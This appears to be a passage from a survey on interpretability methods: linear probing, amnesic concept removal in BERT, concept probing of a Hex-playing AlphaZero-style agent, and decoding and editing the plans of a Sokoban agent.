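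Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still measure decodability by selectivity. They also calculate how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes along the directions that a probe uses, then subtract the same quantity for a control task. In two language models tracked through training, the decodability of most concepts rose and stayed high, but for several of those concepts the sensitivity peaked early and then fell.

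### Removing the concept

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used from every activation vector. For a vector *h* and a direction *w* of length 1, the result is:

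*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

They then fitted a new probe to what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For properties with many labels, each round removes several directions. Finally, they passed the altered activations through the rest of BERT and measured its word predictions.

Deleting anything from a network may harm it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the altered network the true labels for the removed property and retrained its output stage. If performance recovered, the loss of that property could explain the damage.

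BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. Four of the six properties gave these results:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
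| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. But in this version of the experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, removing phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers also had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers, and they may still be decodable in its last layer even though they no longer affect its predictions there.

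### When removal goes wrong

The procedure can remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. To erase a 45-tag version of part of speech, the original method had removed 765 directions from activations with 768 dimensions.

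Two newer methods needed to remove only 45 directions. This lowered word prediction from 94.1% to between 65% and 71%, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but the original method greatly exaggerated the effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Removing too much would make a property look more important than it is, so the original method's flaw does not explain why removing phrase boundaries was harmless.

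Removal can also delete the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the concept. Suppose the researcher trains the probe for the two-unit agent on images from a road where the car in front brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead. The training data then contain only two activation vectors, (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the linear classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses *u*₁ alone.

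Deleting that direction sets *u*₁ to 0, and the braking outputs in the table's four rows change from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, −½, ½, 0. The agent no longer brakes properly, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using the pedestrian concept. The deletion also makes the output change when a pedestrian appears.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a widest-margin probe can pick up features that are only correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. The correlation need not be perfect, and it only has to hold among the examples closest to the boundary.

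They also tested the prediction on classifiers that did not use a given concept. To obtain these, they held the concept constant during training, as Ravichander and colleagues had. Repeatedly removing the concept eventually reduced accuracy on a synthetic task to chance. The same happened on natural language inference whenever the concept and the answer were correlated in the probe's data. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the concept. Comparing the results with the removal of random directions would probably not expose the error, because removing random directions is less likely to damage the features that the task needs.

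The opposite failure is to remove too little. Many studies delete a single probe direction and treat a small effect as evidence that the network does not use the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains the mistake with a layer that stores the same value twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, *y*). A new probe can then read the second copy perfectly, and the network may be reading that copy too.

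Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd number of 1s. On this task and one about combining permutations, deleting a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, so the networks appeared not to use the value they were tracking. Deleting many directions, as amnesic probing does, removed between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9% of it. Many of the amnesic probing runs reached a limit of 100 directions while a probe could still recover some information about the value, so the removal was often incomplete.

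*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles, which are closer to game-playing than word prediction is. Linear probes could decode many task variables from the network, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones. This result fits the "decodable but unused" pattern, but by Jiang's argument it would be convincing only if newly fitted probes also failed to decode those variables after the removal.

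Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure in BERT. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the removal method used in amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in the last layer. A method that switched the property to its other value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

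Canby and colleagues suggest that switching works better than removal because it corresponds to a possible sentence. "The boy" can become "the boys", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. They tested one model on one grammatical task, and no method was reliable at every layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats both requirements, so intervening cleanly is still a problem. Experiments that steer an agent by adding probe vectors to its activations, as in Sokoban, resemble switching more than removal.

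### When a linear probe finds nothing

A failed linear probe does not show that a concept is absent. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two units is on. The activations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are examples of it, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. The next layer can still compute the concept exactly:

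max(0, *u*₁ − *u*₂) + max(0, *u*₂ − *u*₁)

Elazar and colleagues found signs of such hidden information in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. The information had probably survived in a form that the linear probes could not detect. So removing a concept until no linear probe can detect it may still leave it available to the network.

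Activations can also affect a network's output when probes recover little information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing middle-layer activations at the objects' locations in an object-counting image network changed its count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the activations had no effect.

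A larger probe might find a concept that a linear probe misses, but it is also more likely to learn the concept during its own training instead of detecting it in the network. Hewitt and Liang ran into this problem when they probed ELMo for grammatical links between words. A probe with a hidden layer was more accurate than a simpler one (92.3% against 89.0%), but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task) was slightly negative.

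### What carries over to reinforcement-learning agents

The two-unit example applies to any neural network, however it was trained. In any network, a probe may also learn the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network, and information from the input may survive without being useful. AlphaZero's layers are large enough to hold many irrelevant details.

The effect of pretrained embeddings does not carry over to agents that start from random weights. A large part of what Ravichander and colleagues measured therefore does not apply to these agents, since probes on their randomly initialised networks were only about 61% to 71% accurate. But an agent built on a pretrained image or language model could inherit human concepts, as their other networks did.

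The AlphaZero study also had two controls that this experiment lacked, the raw board and an untrained network, so information carried over from the input cannot explain its main results. But training could make a concept readable by a probe as a by-product of learning something related, so those controls are not evidence that the network uses the concept either.

Researchers could repeat the language experiment with agents in small environments. They could train one driving agent on roads where pedestrians sometimes step out and another on roads where a barrier always keeps them away, then probe both for "pedestrian ahead". If the probes scored equally well on both agents, a high score in that environment would not show that an agent uses the concept. This design is much harder to apply to chess, because nobody can make king safety irrelevant without changing the game.

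Removing a concept from a game-playing agent is especially risky. Researchers usually choose concepts that matter for winning, so the concepts correlate with the agent's value estimate, and correlation made the probes unreliable in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. One precaution is to fit the probe on a set of positions in which the concept and the value estimate vary independently. Canby and colleagues balanced their data in a similar way for the probes that checked their interventions.

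Researchers also need to measure the effect on behaviour separately. Elazar and colleagues counted errors in predicting single words, but an agent's move changes the situations it meets next. A small change in its move probabilities could decide a game, or a search such as AlphaZero's could correct the change before the agent moves. The agent might also use a concept to estimate the value of a position but not to choose a move, so researchers have to test the two outputs separately.

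## Hex: checking probes against play

One way to test whether an agent uses a concept is to give it a position that it can win only by applying the concept. Lovering and colleagues combined such behavioural tests with linear probes to compare what an agent's network encodes with what the agent does. They tested for nine concepts from guides for human Hex players.

### The game and its patterns

A Hex board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, nine by nine in this study. The players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and pieces never move or leave the board. Black wins by joining the top edge to the bottom edge with an unbroken chain of black pieces, and White wins by joining the left edge to the right edge with white ones. A player can block the other completely only by finishing their own chain, so there are no draws.

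The agent came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents through self-play and published them. Lovering and colleagues used the strongest, a network with eight layers of 512 units and a search that examines 64 positions before each move. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play. As Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. The network's design doesn't encode which cells are neighbours, so the agent had to learn this during training.

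The bridge is the simplest of the nine concepts. Seymour's strategy guide, *Hex*, introduces it with white pieces on c6 and e5. The two pieces do not touch, but the empty cells d5 and d6 each touch both of them. If Black plays in one of these cells, White can join the pieces by playing in the other, so players treat the pieces as already joined.

A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. One example is in a pattern players call the useless triangle, where black pieces occupy four consecutive neighbours of an empty cell. The other two neighbours are empty and touch each other. White gains nothing by playing in the middle, because a white chain through it could go directly between those two neighbours. Black gains nothing either, because the four black pieces already form a chain, and a black piece on either remaining neighbour would touch it.

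| Concepts | What a player learns from them |
|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | These pieces are as good as joined, whatever the opponent does |
| Edge template | This piece is as good as joined to the edge |
| Bottleneck | The attacker will be forced into a row of moves along the edge (a ladder) and will not break through |
| Ladder escape | A piece further along the edge lets the attacker break through after all |
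| Dead cell | Nobody should play here |
| Captured cells | If the opponent plays one of these two cells, playing the other makes the opponent's piece dead |

Lovering and colleagues also distinguished short-term from long-term versions of a concept. A bridge is short-term if chains already run from its two pieces to the player's edges, so that completing it wins the game. A bridge alone in the middle of the board is long-term.

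### Boards for the probes

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, using 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. To make a board with a bridge, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. For the short-term version, they also connected the pattern to the edges. The boards without a bridge had the same numbers of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the bridge were scattered, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces.

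They trained a separate linear probe on each layer and on the raw board. For a control, they shuffled the cells of every board using the same random rearrangement, so if the contents of e5 moved to b2 on one board, they did so on all of them. They then ran the shuffled boards through the network and trained new probes to predict the original labels. Selectivity is the original probes' accuracy minus the control probes' accuracy.

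Hewitt and Liang's control task randomised the labels, but this one keeps the labels and makes the boards meaningless by shuffling their cells. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, so a linear probe on the raw input should do equally well on both by attaching each weight to the cell's new location. An untrained network of this type should not favour the real boards either, because its random weights treat no two cells as neighbours. If a probe on a trained layer does clearly better on real boards than on shuffled ones, that is evidence that training has adapted the network to the board's real layout.

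The gap is weaker evidence that the network represents a bridge in particular. When the researchers scattered two pieces at random, the pieces usually landed far apart. A probe could therefore tell most of these boards from real bridges even if the network represented only "two friendly pieces close together", and shuffling the cells would destroy that closeness too. Near misses, such as two pieces side by side, would have been a harder test.

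### Boards for the agent to play

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept. A bridge test starts with two black pieces that form a bridge across two empty cells, A and B. One black chain runs from the top edge to the first piece, and another from the bottom edge to the second. White has a chain from the left edge that reaches A and a chain from the right edge that reaches B. The researchers then add as few random pieces as needed to make the position legal.

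The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers play A for White. White's left-hand chain now reaches the cell next to B, and only B separates it from the right-hand chain.
2. The agent moves for Black. If it plays B, the two black chains join and Black wins.
3. If the agent plays anywhere else, White plays B and wins.

The larger patterns need longer sequences, but the agent again wins only if it gives the expected answers. For each position, the researchers recorded the move the agent chose after searching and the move its policy network would have chosen without search.

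Dead and captured cells need a different test because they are places where a player should not move. The agent played both sides from a board containing such a cell until the game ended, and it passed if neither side filled the cell.

### What the agent learned, and in which layers

By the end of training, the agent could use all the positive concepts (every concept in the table except dead and captured cells) to win games. Probes also decoded most of them with high selectivity, which was somewhat higher for the short-term versions than for the long-term ones. Probes detected the ladder patterns easily, but the control probes did nearly as well, so selectivity was low. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders occur only along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements. A probe can presumably memorise so few arrangements even on shuffled boards.

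Probes for short-term concepts were most accurate in the final layers, and by the end of training probes for long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers. Agents with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may take more layers to compute, because recognising that a bridge wins immediately requires combining information from across the board. These concepts also bear directly on the next move, so they may be clearest close to the output. They see a similar pattern in McGrath and colleagues' chess results, where check was clearest at a later layer than material, although that study was not designed to compare the two types of concept.

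Human players see a bridge in the middle of the board and a bridge that wins the game as the same pattern in different surroundings, but the agent's network may represent them differently. Each kind of bridge had its own probes, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on one kind would detect the other. If it would not, the agent might have two narrower concepts instead of the single concept people have.

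### Search before network

Copies of the agent saved during training show the order in which these abilities appeared. Performance on the behavioural tests began to rise about halfway through training. The full agent, which uses search, began to improve on these tests before the policy network alone did, and before probe accuracy began to rise. Lovering and colleagues dated the start of an improvement to when a score was 5% above its starting value. Behaviour and probe accuracy both levelled off near the end of training.

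They conclude that search found the concepts before the network learned to represent them. This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the policy network learns to imitate search, but the opposite order was also possible. The network could have begun to represent bridges while learning to estimate who was winning, and search could then have relied on those estimates.

They also checked whether the agent began by learning the layout of the board. The network's first layer has a set of weights for each cell, and the researchers measured how similar these sets were. The weights of neighbouring cells became more alike during training, and by the 15th of 20 checkpoints the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours. However, this similarity began to rise only after behaviour had started to improve. The network did learn something relevant earlier, since the correct move began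 to stand out from the alternatives before the agent reliably chose it, but it is unclear what.

It may also be too generous to say that search found the concept. In the bridge test, the game is one move from its end, so a search that tries B reaches a finished game and gets the result from the rules, without recognising any pattern. Search alone evidently wasn't enough, since the full agent also failed many tests early in training, probably because the network influences which moves the search tries. But the early successes could still come from looking a move or two ahead. If so, search supplied correct answers in individual positions, and the pattern connecting those positions appeared only when the network learned to predict the answers.

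Another finding supports the idea that networks absorb what search does. Jones found that on a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones measured overall strength, not any particular concept.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *When Search Teaches Style*. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Go and on Gomoku, a game won by getting five pieces in a row. During training, hand-written rules steered some agents' search towards moves that answered an immediate threat. The researchers then switched the rules off and counted how often each agent defended correctly. In Gomoku, agents trained with the rules did so 26.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for agents trained without them. In Go, the rates were 33.8% and 0.6%. With the rules switched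 back on, the rate was close to 100%.

The networks had therefore learned some, but far from all, of what the rules had made the search do. In a separate comparison, the trained agents' advantage was 17.3 percentage points on familiar types of threat but only 1.3 points on arrangements unlike those in training. If Hex agents absorb search in the same way, a network could pass many tests for a concept after learning only a collection of particular shapes.

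### Why the agent plays dead cells

In about 25% of the tests for dead and captured cells, the fully trained agent still made moves that could not affect the result. Seymour tells human players never to play in a dead cell because it wastes a move. Henderson and Hayward, who analyse Hex mathematically, also call such moves useless.

Whether a wasted move matters to the agent depends on its training objective. Lovering and colleagues give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

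(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first two terms express AlphaZero's usual training aims, which are for the value estimate *v* to match the result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and for the network's probability *p* for each move *a* to match the search's probability π. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. None of the terms includes the number of moves, so a win in three moves counts the same as a win in thirty.

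The agent does not always take the quickest win. In one position, Black could win immediately, but in most of 100 runs the search chose a move that created two ways to win on the next turn. In another, Black had a guaranteed win through three bridges, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Its value estimates for nearly all the available moves were above 0.98, so it had little reason to prefer the quicker ones. For the same reason, the tests for positive concepts threaten the agent with immediate defeat. Without that threat, when the researchers left White's chains unconnected, the agent passed the tests less often because it sometimes took a slower route to victory.

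Similar agents waste moves in other games. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) attributes their slack play in won positions to the same cause, and adds that it occasionally makes them lose. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) changes the objective by having a Go agent also estimate its chance of winning within a given number of moves, so that its search can prefer faster wins.

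A concept can therefore be useful to people but nearly useless to an agent that plays the same game extremely well. A human player who spots a dead cell has one less cell to think about and avoids losing time. The Hex agent receives no reward for either. Lovering and colleagues require a concept to be useful, and whether it is depends on the player's goals.

The agent may also sometimes fail to recognise dead and captured cells, which were harder to decode than the other concepts. Lovering and colleagues leave open both this explanation and indifference. The test cannot distinguish the two, partly because the agent plays both sides to the end. The losing side has no good moves left, so playing in a dead cell does it no harm either. The test is arguably too strict for captured cells, since Seymour allows a winning player to fill them when an opponent refuses to concede.

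A fairer test would use positions in which Black wins with correct play but loses after wasting a single move, so that playing a dead cell is a real mistake. If the agent avoided dead cells in those positions and filled them only in settled games, we could conclude that it can tell them apart from useful cells when the difference matters.

### From the probe's errors to the agent's

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their boards are artificial. A pattern surrounded by random enemy pieces may never occur when the agent plays itself, and its network may process such boards differently from ordinary ones. They point out that the human games used to probe AlphaZero were also unlike the games it had trained on. However, artificial boards let them control exactly which pieces differed between positions with and without a concept.

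They also concede that every test of a positive concept could be described as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". An agent with that one general skill might pass them all without distinguishing a crescent from a trapezoid. However, the agent's performance differed somewhat between concepts, and interrupting the chain still required the moves that each pattern calls for. The differences in performance could also arise because some patterns need longer sequences of correct replies, so they are modest evidence that the agent holds nine separate concepts.

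Probes can detect a bridge, and the agent can win with one, but the study's main limitation is that it does not show that the agent wins because of the information the probes detect. Its policy network might choose B using other features of the position. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* looked for such a connection in chess. Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's network without any positions that contained a given concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, and measured how much playing strength each version lost. They found that a linear probe's accuracy was a somewhat unreliable guide to how much a concept mattered for play.

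Researchers could look for a closer connection between the probe's results and the agent's play in Hex by running both on the same boards. If the agent usually missed the winning reply on boards where the probe missed the bridge, the two failures might have a common source. But crowded or unusual boards could also make both fail for unrelated reasons. To settle the matter, researchers would need to intervene on the activations that encode the bridge.

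## Sokoban: changing an agent's decoded plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded what looked like a plan from an agent's activations, edited it, and checked whether the agent followed the edited version. The Hex study lacked this kind of intervention.

### The puzzle and the agent

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player must push every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Because of this, researchers often use the game to study planning.

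The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure like AlphaZero's. It gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

The agent's network is recurrent, so activations from one move carry over to the next. Each of its three layers stores an 8 × 8 grid of positions, one for each square of the board, with 32 activations at each. These activations are the layer's cell state. In every round of computation, called a tick, each layer updates the activations at each position using those at neighbouring positions. The network runs three ticks before every move.

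Earlier work had found that agents of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few moves, which gives the network extra ticks of computation. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help an agent that uses a complicated set of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues would call the agent a planner only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

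### Concepts taken from the agent's own future

The researchers probed for two concepts. Each labels every square up, down, left, right or never. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there during the rest of the level. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so during the rest of the level.

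The researchers could assign these labels only after a level was over, so they ran the agent, recorded its moves, and then labelled each earlier position according to what happened afterwards. The chess labels came from Stockfish's formula and the Hex patterns from guides for human players, but the Sokoban labels come from the agent's own behaviour, so another agent could produce different labels for the same board. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain a forecast of what this particular agent will do, which is closer to a plan, or to the agent's model of itself, than to a concept from human vocabulary.

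Researchers still chose which forms of plan to test for. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents its plan as a list of its next ten moves, which may seem a more natural form. The probes for this list read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent's plan seems to be closer to a set of directions marked on the board than to a list of moves.

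Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether the agent forms plans, without showing them the 2025 findings. The best system, a team of AI agents, recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings and did better at decoding plans than at changing them. Four comparison systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings. Judging by their records, choosing unsuitable concepts to probe for early on seems to have held back all their later work.

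### Decoding the plan

A "1×1" probe predicts each square's label from only the 32 activations at the corresponding position. It has one weight per activation for each of the five labels, or 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, which is far too few to learn Sokoban. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of each square, which encodes its contents, such as a wall or a box. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

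Most squares have the label "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. For the agent's own movements, a probe that always answered "never" would be right about four times in five. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The two combine into an F1 score:

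F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so each rare direction counts as much as "never". Always answering "never" would score only about 0.18.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box push direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

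The baseline is weak because one square's contents carry almost no information about a route across the board. When the probes could use a 3 × 3 patch of squares, the baseline scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, while the network's best scores rose only slightly, to 0.90 and 0.95. The network evidently gathers information from around the board and stores a forecast for each square at that square's position.

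Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded labels usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the decoded route first took a box through a corridor, but the agent could not have reached the side of the box it needed to push from. At later ticks, a longer route replaced this one. Bush and colleagues read such cases as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they selected these examples and designed the levels to make the plans easy to see.

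They also measured how plans improve with time by holding the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks. Since the labels record what the agent later did, the decoded routes were getting closer to its eventual behaviour.

A further test used levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half the levels when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan has to spread back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

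The decoded plans were not always sensible. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan only sometimes switched to it. Plans also formed on boards without the agent, and on some of those boards they later faded.

### Editing the plan

A forecast of the agent's behaviour could still be a by-product that the agent never uses. To find out, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations. If *g* is the vector of 32 activations at the position (*x*, *y*) and *w*ₖ is the probe's weight vector for label *k*, the edit is:

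*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

The probe's score for label *k* is *w*ₖ · *g*, so the edit raises it by *w*ₖ · *w*ₖ, which is always positive. Researchers call this steering, whereas amnesic probing removes a concept from the representation. They have also amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero.

The tests used two sets of 200 hand-made levels. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, it can push one of the boxes to a target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short option. The researchers then made two edits:

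1. At every step, they added the vector for "never" at the squares on the short route.
2. They added the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had made that move.

An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the interventions with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

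| Layer edited | Agent routes, trained probe | Agent routes, random | Box routes, trained probe | Box routes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better in every layer, but random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. The random vectors' results also varied widely. For agent routes in layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked in more than half the levels. The trained vectors' success with box routes in layer 3 is the hardest to explain by disturbance alone, because random vectors almost never worked there.

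Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rates much more for agent routes than for box routes. A large part of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from discouraging the short route rather than suggesting the long one.

The researchers ran a more demanding test on 200 levels with blocked corridors like those described above, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. In one version, they marked the target at the corridor's mouth as a square the agent would step onto on its way in. The edit didn't specify what to do with the box beside the target, but when they made this change in layer 2, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Editing one part of the plan had changed another part in a way that made sense. The edit is unlikely to have worked just by disturbing the agent, because the agent had to play the rest of the level correctly.

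Similar experiments on other networks show again that a concept can be easier to decode in one layer but have more influence on behaviour in another. In a nine-layer agent, the probes for box routes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing layer 6 was far more effective. In a non-recurrent agent with 24 blocks of layers, edits to the first block worked very well, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that this network forms a rough plan early, while it is still easy to change.

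### What can go wrong with steering

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the network normally uses that direction. One concern is the size of the edit. When Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by different strengths, success fell if the edits were too weak or too strong. They attribute the failure of strong edits to activations leaving the range that the network normally produces. Successful edits may also push activations outside that range, especially when they change several squares at every step.

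An edit can also act through a normally inactive pathway, as in the two-unit driving agent from the discussion of probes. When a pedestrian appears on an empty road, the agent's activations change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but the braking output stays at 0. If a researcher takes the activations for the empty road and replaces only *u*₁ with its value from the pedestrian image, the result is (1, 1), which the network never produces by itself, and the braking output rises to ½. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent brakes for pedestrians. Replacing both units gives (1, 0) and correctly leaves the output at 0.

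Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion, and they found cases of it in language models. They describe the misleading direction as a combination of two others:

*v* = (*v*_disconnected + *v*_dormant) / √2

Activations along the disconnected direction differ between the two inputs but don't affect the output, while those along the dormant direction could affect the output but are the same for both inputs. In the driving example, the disconnected direction is (1, −1)/√2 and the dormant direction is (1, 1)/√2. Combining them gives (1, 0), the direction of *u*₁. Changing *u*₁ alone therefore uses a difference that has no effect on the output to change the activation along the dormant direction, which the pedestrian would not have changed.

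One check is to also replace the whole layer's activations and compare the effects. In a task where a language model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, editing an illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which compares these figures, also notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. A mismatch between the two effects therefore suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one. Keeping an edit to a normal size doesn't rule out an idle pathway either. Other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

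The illusion is less likely in the Sokoban experiments than in those of Makelov and colleagues, who found their illusory direction by searching for one that changed the output. Bush and colleagues fitted their vectors only to predict labels, and giving weight to a direction that never varies with the label does not improve a probe's predictions. But Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe can rely on features that merely accompany a concept, and a vector that includes such features could still have misleading effects. A researcher could test for this in Sokoban by copying the entire activations at the relevant squares from an episode in which the agent took the long route.

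### How the network builds its plan

A more thorough answer is to trace how the network normally constructs a plan and turns it into a move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this for a separately trained agent of the same design. They examined its 96 channels, each made up of one particular activation at every position in a layer. They could read the plan without a probe in 59 of them, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

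Some of the network's weights extend a planned route by one square in a channel's direction, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. The stronger of two competing routes suppresses the weaker. The growth from both ends matches the two-way search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of decoded plans.

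Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account by changing the corresponding part of the network. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active. When they made the activations at a wall positive, the plan went through the wall. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

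Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. This agent therefore relies on its plan, and the evidence does not depend on adding an artificial vector.

The same study compared edits to the channels with edits based on probes, counting how often each made the agent take a different move that the researchers chose. For box movements, edits to the channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits based on probes 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. This conclusion fits the result for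 the agent's movements but is too strong for box movements, where the difference is within the margins of error. These rates are not comparable with the route results of Bush and colleagues, who edited a different network and counted whole levels rather than single moves.

Bush and colleagues edited the cell state. In this design, each layer also has a hidden state, which the network computes from the cell state. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by only 21.3%, but doing the same to the hidden state made the agent fail every level. If Bush and colleagues' network works in the same way, they edited a store that normally carries little of the plan from one move to the next. The edits could still have affected the network's usual planning process, since the hidden state depends on the cell state and the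 two look much alike.

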